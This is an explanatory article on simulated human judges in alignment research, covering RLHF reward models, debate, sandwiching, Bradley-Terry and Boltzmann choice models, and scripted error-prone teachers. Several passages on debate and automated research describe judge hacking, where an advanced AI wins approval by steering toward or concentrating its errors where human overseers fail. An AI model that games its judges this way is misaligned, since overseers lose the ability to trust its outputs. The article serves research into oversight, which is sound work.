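# Simulated human judges in AI alignment research: the models of human cognition behind them and their limits

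## What a simulated judge is and why researchers use one

AI alignment is the task of making artificial intelligence systems reliably do what people want. Much of it depends on human judges, who decide how good a system's output is. A simulated judge is a model that researchers use in place of a human judge in an experiment, a training run or a mathematical proof. Some are one-line formulas for the probability that a person picks one answer over another. Others are language models instructed to answer as a layperson would.

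Researchers use simulated judges mainly because people are slow and expensive, and nobody can wipe their memory between trials. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, collected 400 human verdicts on AI-written arguments about detective stories. They took one verdict from each participant, at $4.50 for about fifteen minutes' work. In the same project, six language models each judged all 68 versions of the arguments, starting every time from an empty context. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, could not rule out that training an advanced system would need thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions to tens of millions of short interactions.

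### How human judgements train an AI

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method, a language model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator marks the best one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. During the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ordinary RLHF therefore already contains a simulated judge, since the reward model scores these responses without a person having to assess each one.

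The reward model can learn only what the comparisons contain. Random slips by annotators mostly cancel out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns a systematic error, one that recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case, as if it were a preference. Liu and colleagues list length, persuasiveness and agreement with the annotator's own views among the features that can sway a judgement without making the answer more correct.

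Irving and Askell give three reasons besides bias why sincere people give wrong answers. The judge may lack the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, takes knowledge of both medicine and law. The question may need more thinking than a person can do in the time available, as with designing the best transit system for a city. The correct answer may also depend on the community, as with how much of an investor's money a trustee should return in an economic trust game.

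### When the AI knows more than the judge

These problems get worse as the AI's abilities overtake the judge's. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a person who reads AI-written code and may be unable to tell whether it will run. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that aim to let judges supervise systems that know more or can do more than the judges themselves.

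One such method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems. Two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes. In an example from Irving and Askell, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange but could not have produced it unaided. Proponents hope that true answers win when both sides play as well as possible.

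Consultancy is the comparison condition for debate. A single AI argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. The judge still hears from a better-informed AI, but no opponent argues against it. If judges do better under debate than under consultancy, with everything else equal, the adversarial structure caused the improvement.

Irving and Askell described debate as an amplifier that gives a strong judge more reasoning power but strengthens a weak judge's biases, because the debaters learn to appeal to them. They suspected that debate works above some threshold of judge ability and fails below it, though they called this only an intuition. They did not know which side of the threshold people fall on.

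The first debate experiment used a simulated judge instead of a human. Irving and colleagues had two agents compete to convince an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The result shows that debate can help a judge that has very little information. It is much weaker evidence about human judges, because a pixel classifier, unlike a person, cannot be flattered or lose track of an argument.

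### The parts of a simulated judge

Simulated judges differ a great deal in their workings but share an outline. The inputs are the output under judgement (an answer, a pair of answers, a debate transcript), what the judge knows, and the instructions about what to look for. An internal rule turns these into a verdict, which may be a choice, a score or a degree of confidence. In symbols,

v = f(x, k, q)

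where x is the output under judgement, k the judge's knowledge, q the instructions and v the verdict. Often f gives a probability for each possible verdict, since the same person may answer differently on different days. The human model is the set of assumptions about values, knowledge and errors that a researcher relies on in claiming that a person would have judged the same way.

For the pixel classifier, x is a handful of pixels, f is whatever the network learned in training, and v is a digit. For the language models in the detective study, x is a six-turn dialogue and v is the name of a suspect. It is harder to determine what these models know about the case. The human participants had not read the source story and learned about the case from the debaters. But people read these stories on a puzzle website, so a language model's training data might include one of them along with its solution.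 A simulated judge that uses the same rule as a person can still go wrong because it knows something the person does not.

### Running experiments

The most obvious use of a simulated judge is to test something on a model before, or instead of, testing it on people. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks could win debates for either side. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a particular bias, such as the tendency to trust jargon or favour longer arguments, and showed the result to the six language models. They kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict toward the side with the rewritten speeches and moved none away. Otherwise they generated a new version.

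People then judged the debates that passed the screening. Across the 369 participants left after exclusions, the tricks shifted verdicts toward the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. The screening would have removed any trick that fools people but not language models, so the study can't show how such tricks affect human judges. The 8.6-point estimate also applies only to manipulations that had already worked on a model, and an unscreened set might have a larger or smaller effect.

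In that design, a faulty simulated judge reduces coverage but doesn't decide the result, because people make the final judgment. If an experiment ends with the simulated judge's verdict, the judge's faults directly affect the conclusion, and a researcher may declare an oversight method safe even though real people would fail at it.

The danger remains even when a simulated judge matches people's overall accuracy, because it can still make different mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgements on 3,957 safety-related items. Committees of three unassisted people were right on 62.5% of them, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. Yet only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so exactly one of them was right on more than a quarter of the items. Errors also correlated less between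 people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60).

### Inferring what people want

Researchers can also use a model of human judgment to infer a person's values from their choices. They assume a rule for how people choose, then solve for the values that would make the observed choices likely. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, works this way. So does the training of many reward models, which usually relies on a simple formula in which people pick better options more often.

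If the assumed rule is wrong, the method treats errors as values. Suppose an annotator cannot check either of two medical answers and picks the longer one because it looks more diligent. A model that doesn't account for this habit will treat length as something the annotator values, and an AI that learns from the model will pad its answers. Correcting for length creates the opposite risk, since some people do want the extra detail and the correction would discard that preference. The choices alone may not show whether an annotator wanted more detail or took length as a sign of diligence.

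A deeper worry is that people may not have a clean set of values underneath their errors. Irving and Askell cite the economist Robert Sugden, who objects to picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, the researcher partly decides what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and better data will not settle the question.

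### Proving that an oversight method works

In proofs, researchers model the human judge as an oracle, a component that answers any question it is given. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes the typical case as a tree in which a large question splits into smaller ones and the human oracle answers those at the tips. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that debate with optimal play can settle any question in the class PSPACE, whereas a judge working alone can settle only those in NP. NP is roughly the set of questions whose "yes" answers come with a proof short enough to check quickly. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger, and it includes questions such as who wins certain complicated board games. The judge in this argument is an efficient algorithm that always follows its rule.

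If the model of the human judge is wrong, such a theorem is still true but doesn't apply to people. This matters because safety arguments rely on such theorems. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out the case for trusting an AI research agent after debate training. One of its four claims is that good performance in the debate game implies that the system is mostly honest. That implication fails if debaters can win by steering toward questions that people get wrong.

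A small error rate is also limited reassurance, because the errors may not be random. The alignment team at UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats them as random, but a sufficiently advanced AI might choose where they occur. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a similar warning about AI-run research, where optimisation pressure concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Exploiting a judge's errors in this way to win its approval is called judge hacking.

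### People as stand-ins for future judges

Scalable oversight is hard to test because it is meant for situations where no expert can check the AI's work. Sandwiching avoids this problem while still using real people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the AI is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and experts grade the outcome only at the end. In the terms used above, sandwiching keeps the human rule f and varies only the knowledge k.

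Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions from many fields, or questions about a 5,000-word story with a five-minute limit, and could chat with an unreliable AI assistant. On the exam questions, people alone scored 57%, the model alone scored 66% at best, and people with the model scored 75%. On the story questions, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

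The assistance also led to overconfidence. On exam questions where the group's pooled vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group for scoring far above the others and above the model without help (84% and 89%). They had little choice, since the participants had to stand in for a supervisor who is less capable than the model, but the exclusions show how much the method depends on finding people who lack the relevant knowledge.

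In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an earlier apparent success for simple oversight protocols and found that it was probably partly due to the human evaluators knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. The UK AISI alignment team adds that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that people can easily oversee, in which case sandwiching would hide the failures it is meant to reveal.

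### Why cognitive scientists became involved

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, made the original case for bringing in people who study human judgement professionally. They argued that whether people give good enough answers to train an AI is an empirical question about people, and that machine learning researchers have little training in answering it. Language models in 2019 could not yet hold a serious debate, so they proposed having humans play the AI debaters in front of a human judge, the reverse of having an AI play the judge.

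Their informal trials showed that such a judge can fail for reasons no one would predict from a formula. In one debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't find out, so he or she never corrected the misunderstanding, and the dishonest debater won. In the next trial, they let the judge ask questions throughout.

UK AISI says that paper inspired its list of research problems on systematic human error. In this agenda, UK AISI assumes that the AI knows more than its human raters, and that the quality of its outputs has a right answer in principle, even if nobody can see it at the time. It then asks which arrangements would still push the AI toward good outputs. Candidates include giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers, letting raters talk before they decide, and giving them longer to think. Several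 candidates could backfire. Raters given an AI assistant, for example, may ignore it or follow it uncritically.

Irving is also among the authors of a broader statement of the programme. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgement enters at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing deployed systems, and that its cognitive and social properties remain strikingly under-examined. They name five bottlenecks in the supervision that people can provide:

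- judgement that is biased and shifts with the context
- values that differ from person to person and remain in dispute
- too little attention and working speed for the amount of AI output
- weak counterfactual reasoning, that is, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- gaps in expertise, which leave the judge unable to check the work

A simulated judge that includes only one of these, such as random error in an otherwise well-informed rater, leaves out most of what the authors consider hard about supervision. Researchers can't simply look up the rest. Psychologists have decades of findings on how irrelevant alternatives shift choices and how anchors skew numerical estimates. But most of what AI judges have to read is open-ended text, and *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal for cognitive scientists by several of the same authors, points out that researchers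 have rarely applied these findings to people evaluating it.

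## Judges who choose better options more often

The simplest simulated judge in wide use is a formula that allows for one kind of human error. The judge usually picks the better option but sometimes slips, and slips are rarer when the difference in quality is large. Researchers call such a judge Boltzmann-rational, because the formula has the same shape as the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's distribution for the energies of particles. If r(c) is the value, or reward, of option c, the judge picks c with probability

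P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the judge picks the better option. At β = 0 the judge picks at random, and at very high β the judge almost always picks the best.

With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Most reward models use it, usually with β left at 1. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) still describes it as the predominant model of human preferences in RLHF.

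### Where the formula comes from

The Boltzmann formula builds on a choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. The axiom holds that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has some positive desirability v, and that people pick it with probability v divided by the total for all options. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More* that if desirability is the exponential of reward, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The exponential is an extra assumption. It makes the probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every option's reward leaves them unchanged.

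Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the same formula by another route. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for something good enough instead of finding the best. They represent this as a person whose average reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount ε:

Σ p(c) r(c) = r_max − ε

Many probability distributions p meet this condition. The authors pick the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread, because any other would build in extra information about the person. Solving that problem gives, for every option,

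log p(c) = β r(c) + constant

and taking exponentials of both sides gives the Boltzmann formula. Here β is the multiplier attached to the condition on average reward, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For two options whose rewards differ by 1, a shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of about 0.05 to β = 3. A person who does no better than random picking has β = 0, and one who does worse has a negative β.

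The derivation makes the formula a reasonable default for a researcher who knows only how much reward a judge loses to errors on average. It isn't evidence that people choose this way. Simon's satisficer accepts options above a threshold, but the derivation uses only the average result of a judge's choices, not the rule behind them. A judge who always picks the longer answer could lose as much reward on average as one who errs at random, and both would get the same β.

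### Reading values off choices

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1. A judge with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and a judge with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Researchers usually have to work backwards, from the choice rate P to the gap:

r_A − r_B = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

When the choice rate is 73%, the logarithm is 1, so the gap is 1 if β is 1. A researcher who wrongly assumes that β is 3 will conclude that the gap is one third. Collecting more votes of the same kind can't correct the mistake, because they determine only the product of β and the gap.

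Assuming too high a β does little harm when a system learns from a single kind of feedback, because every gap in value shrinks by the same factor and the best option stays the best. The error matters when the system combines several kinds of feedback that differ in reliability. Suppose accuracy is worth 1 to people and their true β is 1, so they pick an accurate answer over an inaccurate one 73% of the time. They also edit drafts, and from the edits the system correctly infers that brevity is worth 0.5. If it assumes β = 3 for the comparisons, it will value accuracy at only 0.33. Given a long accurate answer and a short inaccurate one, it will then choose the inaccurate one, even though the judges value accuracy more than brevity.

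### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues built a framework on the Boltzmann formula, called reward-rational choice, to combine feedback in this way. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice that reveals what the person wants. The researcher specifies the options the person was choosing from and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour that has a reward. The table gives five of their cases.

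| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two behaviours | The two on show | Itself |
| Switches the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Off: the robot stays where it is. Nothing: it carries on |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction the person could have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Rewards or punishes | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected |
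| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past human actions that would have led to that state |

In the last case, the robot learns from evidence such as an untrodden carpet. If people could have taken a short cut across it but evidently never did, the robot can infer that it should keep off too.

For a series of choices, the system multiplies the probabilities, using a separate β for each. This treats the choices as independent once the reward is known. The system can also use the formula to decide which question to ask next, by estimating how much each kind of feedback would narrow down the reward.

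The framework depends on the researcher guessing the person's options correctly. When a person hits the off switch, for example, nobody observes what else they considered. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the guess could be wrong, and they warn that a robot with a misspecified human model could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Misjudging β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022) write that earlier work typically left β at 1 or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. They simulated people with a known β in small grid worlds and compared three learning systems. One assumed β = 1, one used the true value, and one estimated β from 20 practice answers about known rewards. When the simulated people were very error-prone, the system that estimated β clearly beat the one that assumed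 β = 1 and nearly matched the one that used the true value.

Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the system is weighing two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1. A is better, but the person picks B by mistake. If the system assumes β = 1, that mistake multiplies the odds of the wrong possibility by 2.7, compared with 20 if it assumes β = 3. Because the candidate rewards have a fixed size, the system can't compensate for a high β by shrinking the differences between them, so it treats each choice as stronger evidence than it is.

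Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. But if the person never errs, the true reward fits the choices as well as any other reward, no matter how low the assumed β is. They therefore advise choosing a low β when in doubt.

Guessing β too low can still worsen results if the system chooses its own questions. In one simulation, people were poor at demonstrating a task (β = 0.1) but very good at comparing two attempts (β = 10). A system that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how informative the comparisons were, and choosing questions on that basis noticeably worsened its results. Demonstrations were the most informative feedback when people were reliable (high β), but comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy (low β).

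In a further test with seven real users, estimating β improved learning from demonstrations, which were deliberately hard to give because the controls were slippery, but made no difference for the easy comparisons. The sample was very small, and the method requires telling people what reward to act on, which is simple in a grid world but much harder for questions such as which of two essays is more honest.

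### What the formula assumes about the judge

The Boltzmann formula includes several assumptions about human thinking, and all of them can fail.

- **The judge knows the values.** The true rewards enter the formula directly, with no term for what the judge has read or understood. An annotator may be nearly perfect at spotting spelling mistakes and no better than chance at spotting a wrong drug dose, and a single β can't describe both.
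- **Errors are independent.** A slip on one comparison says nothing about the next. Systematic errors break this assumption.
- **Errors shrink as the gap grows.** At β = 1, the judge picks the better option 52% of the time for a gap of 0.1, and over 99% of the time for a gap of 5.
- **Irrelevant options do not matter.** Adding a third answer leaves the odds between the original two unchanged.

The assumption about gap size is especially doubtful for scalable oversight because it treats differences that matter more as easier to notice. One false step can make a long proof worthless, so the gap in value between it and a correct proof is huge, yet a reader may find the two almost impossible to tell apart. The formula therefore predicts near-certain success in the cases where a more capable AI could most easily mislead a judge.

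### Near-duplicate options

Critics of Luce's axiom found a counterexample to the assumption about irrelevant options within about a year. Bobu and colleagues give a version with paths. A person can reach a goal by two equally good paths, one on the left and one on the right, so the formula gives each a probability of 50%. If there are two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, the formula gives each of the four paths 25%. The probability of going left falls by half, even though the left path hasn't changed.

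They tested this online with 80 people, three of whom failed an attention check. One group saw one good path on each side of an obstacle, and 47.5% of those who took a good path went left. Another group saw the same left path and three similar paths on the right. The Boltzmann formula predicted that 23% would go left, but 41% did.

The alternative model, LESS, divides each option's exponentiated reward by a measure of how many similar options surround it. Three near-identical paths then count as roughly one, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction of 23% but not from the LESS prediction. The test covered only 37 choices, though, so it can't show that LESS is right. The result would also fit a model in which duplicates matter a little.

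### Summed reward or regret

When options unfold over time, the researcher must also decide what r measures. Robot-learning researchers often show people two short clips of behaviour, and most assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, challenge this assumption with an example. One clip ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

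They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a position. The car about to crash has high regret because its driver has thrown away most of V.

To test this, the researchers taught online workers a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had small effects. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people, each between two clips of the game. They scored each model by its average prediction loss, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed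 reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "same" gives any of these models a loss of at least 0.69. The finding is also only about what people compare. Both models use the Boltzmann formula for errors, and the researchers told participants what everything was worth in dollars, so the experiment couldn't test whether judges know the values.

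The regret model assumes more of a judge, who must recognise the best course of action to see how far a clip fell short of it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made good routes hard to find, and the regret model still performed better. Rewards learned under either model led to near-optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but those learned under the regret model did so more often when data was scarce.

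*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret while the algorithm assumes summed reward. The algorithm then learns how each action compares with the best alternative and treats that comparison as the reward. This matters less for chatbots because, as *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes, the standard way of training language models on preferences follows from either assumption. The same paper notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler and has more research behind it.

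### Tests on votes about language models

The largest recent test of Bradley-Terry uses Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote. The site fits one Bradley-Terry score to each model, so how often A beats B and B beats C determines how often A should beat C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) checked this prediction on 1.8 million votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that it fails for related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

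The researchers measured the failure with a multiplier on the score gap, which acts like a separate β for each kind of pair. Relative to pairs of unrelated models, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% win rate into 76%. The likely explanation resembles the one for duplicate paths. Similar answers share most of the features that sway voters for no good reason, so those features cancel out and voters decide based on the remaining differences.

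A smaller set of votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction. The effect for versions depends on how the analysis handles ties, and falls to 1.19 if each tie counts as half a win. The data can't show whether individual voters behave like this or whether the pattern comes from differences between voters. Bakshi and colleagues caution that they tested scores for whole models, so their evidence doesn't establish the same fault in reward models, which score single answers. Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

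Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Plain Bradley-Terry has no outcome for either, because it requires every vote to have a winner. It also can't distinguish two excellent answers from two terrible ones, because its predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

Disagreement between people creates a deeper problem because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the probability of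 such a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. The theorem concerns a mathematical model of preferences, so it doesn't show how often cycles occur in real training data.

Disagreement can distort the rewards even without a cycle. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarises a proof of this by Siththaranjan and colleagues. If preferences depend on information the training system lacks, such as who is voting, Bradley-Terry ranks answers by their average chance of winning rather than by their average value to people. An answer that 60% of people slightly prefer will beat one that the other 40% strongly prefer.

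An option's average chance of winning also depends on which other options it is compared with. In an experiment with synthetic preferences, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) trained a system by RLHF on two options, and it chose the majority favourite almost every time. After the researchers added a third option, the system switched almost entirely to the other original option. Irrelevant options can therefore change what a system learns, even if annotators only see two options at a time.

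### Objections and defences

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that a realistic human model has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task but able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check an AI's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also learn, get tired and lose motivation while giving feedback. This is a position paper that presents no new data and mostly poses research questions. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* offers some later evidence that judges change over time. It reports a rise in "both are bad" votes and attributes to the judges the part that changes in prompts, models and the website don't explain, though that part could also have causes the researchers didn't measure.

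The main argument for the formula, as Lindner and El-Assady concede, is that simple human models keep learning tractable. The formula also lets researchers put comparisons, instructions and off switches on a common scale, which they would lose by building a separate model for each. It can help even when it is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues found that estimating β improved learning from some simulated people with short-sighted or otherwise biased judgement, though not from over-optimistic ones.

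Another defence, from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), is that a reward model's exact probabilities don't matter for optimisation if it puts answers in the right order. This argument works well when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less convincing for the standard RLHF objective, which averages rewards over many prompts and subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model, so the size of the differences between rewards affects the result. The argument also assumes that a correct order exists, which fails if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

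Some developers clean their data to fit the Bradley-Terry formula. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, treats the formula as a smooth approximation to noisy and partly inconsistent preferences. Its pipeline corrects or gives less weight to labels that create cycles. Its mix of human and AI labelling reached 93% agreement on objective questions, against 81% for people alone, and 84% against 76% on subjective ones. On subjective questions, however, a cycle may reflect real disagreement between people, which the cleaning would remove as an error.

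Giving each person and task its own β would answer part of Lindner and El-Assady's objection, but β would still describe only how often a judge errs. A positive β can't make the worse option more likely to be chosen, so it can't represent an annotator who reliably prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

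## Judges with systematic errors

The Boltzmann formula can't represent a judge who reliably picks the worse option in some kinds of cases. To study systematic errors like this, researchers write them into a simulated judge by hand. They decide what the judge values and how it errs, so they can check whether a learning system recovers the values or treats the errors as values too. They can't run this check on real people, because nobody has independent access to what a person values.

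### Scripted errors in B-Pref

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a set of these judges to test algorithms that learn from comparisons. The algorithms control simulated robots that have to walk, press a button or sweep an object into a goal. Each task has a true reward, which the algorithm never sees. The simulated judge, which Lee and colleagues call a teacher, does see it, and compares short clips of the robot's behaviour. Earlier studies had used a perfect teacher that always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. The B-Pref teacher handles each pair of clips in four steps:

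1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold δ_skip, it skips the pair.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, it declares a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip.
3. Otherwise it picks one of the clips using the Boltzmann formula.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its choice.

In the third step, the value of a clip is a discounted total of its rewards:

S = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t

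Here r_t is the reward at time step t, H is the length of the clip, and γ sets how much the teacher discounts the earlier parts of the clip. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. Lee and colleagues started from the perfect teacher and changed one setting at a time.

| Teacher | Setting | How it judges |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β infinite, γ = 1, ε = 0, no thresholds | Always prefers the higher total |
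| Stoc | β = 1 | Errs at random, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one verdict in ten, however obvious the pair |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |
| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | Declines pairs in which both clips are poor |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | Declares ties on close pairs |

Both thresholds equal a tenth of the total reward the robot currently earns in an average clip of that length, so they rise as the robot improves.

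The Myopic teacher can be badly wrong. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step in which it walks properly. In one 50-step clip, it walks for the first 40 steps and then falls over. In another, it flounders for 40 steps and walks for the last 10. The true totals are 40 and 10, but the discounted totals are 3.4 and 6.5, so the teacher prefers the worse clip. Because its β is infinite, it makes the same choice every time.

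### What the errors did to learning

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO is an updated version of a method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. PEBBLE is more recent and re-scores the robot's past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both fit their reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula.

Both algorithms learned fairly well from the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, but often did poorly with Stoc and Mistake. On the four-legged walking robot, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the Oracle. A plausible reason is that the Oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are nearly identical, so the reward model learns a difference that barely exists.

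The algorithms had trouble with Stoc because they had too few comparisons to average out the noise (at most 2,000 in the walking tasks), not because they used the wrong human model. Bradley-Terry assumes this kind of noise. Mistake also adds noise, but it doesn't fit the model, since Bradley-Terry doesn't allow for a judge who gets one obvious case in ten wrong. Lee and colleagues tried to correct for this by treating each verdict as only 95% certain, but the gain was marginal.

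B-Pref includes only one teacher with a systematic error, Myopic, which errs in the same direction on the same kind of clip. Stoc and Mistake err at random, and Skip and Equal don't give wrong verdicts. Lee and colleagues plot Myopic's results without discussing them. They acknowledge it is possible that no single teacher matches a real person, though other researchers can combine the settings to make more complicated teachers.

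### Changing how a simulated person plans

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered a much wider range of errors. Their simulated people act in a small world, and a system tries to infer what they want from what they do. A perfectly rational person works out the value V of each position s with a rule called the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ V(s′)]

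The sum covers every position s′ the action might lead to, and P is the probability of reaching that position. The person adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next position, then takes the action with the highest expected total. Chan and colleagues produced each irrationality by changing one part of this rule.

| Part changed | Irrationality | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| max | Boltzmann noise | The person takes better actions more often, but not always |
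| P | Illusion of control | Likely outcomes seem more certain than they are, or less |
| P | Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes seem more likely than they are, or less |
| r | Prospect bias | Large gains and losses feel compressed, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| The sum of r and V | Extremal | The most intense moment counts, not the total |
| γ | Short-sightedness | The person discounts the future heavily, or looks only h steps ahead |
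| γ | Hyperbolic discounting | The person discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

Each irrationality has a number that sets its strength. For optimism, this number is ω. The person multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales the results to add up to one. A positive ω makes the person an optimist, and a negative ω makes them a pessimist.

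The main experiment used 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten positions and 64 possible rewards. The system used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each reward from up to 30 observed actions. Chan and colleagues scored it by the probability it assigned to the true reward.

### Why a known bias can help

For every irrationality except prospect bias, the system learned more from an irrational person than from a rational one at some strength of the irrationality, provided it knew the type and strength. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism improved learning the most. This comparison uses the most favourable strength for each irrationality, though, and many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

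This is because a rational person may do the same thing for many different reasons. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, one worth θ and the other worth nothing. A rational person takes the valuable action whether θ is 1 or 10, so an observer can't tell from the choice how large θ is. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time when θ is 1 and 88% of the time when θ is 2. Each value of θ gives a different rate, so anyone who knows the exact rate can calculate θ.

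The proof assumes that the observer knows the rate exactly, but learning it that precisely may take a very large number of choices. At θ = 9 the person slips about once in 8,000 choices, and at θ = 10 about once in 22,000.

A driving simulation showed the same effect with far less data. A driver wanted to merge between two slower cars, and the system had to infer which of four weights the driver put on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, and the system gave the true weight a typical probability of 25%, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared a lot about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%.

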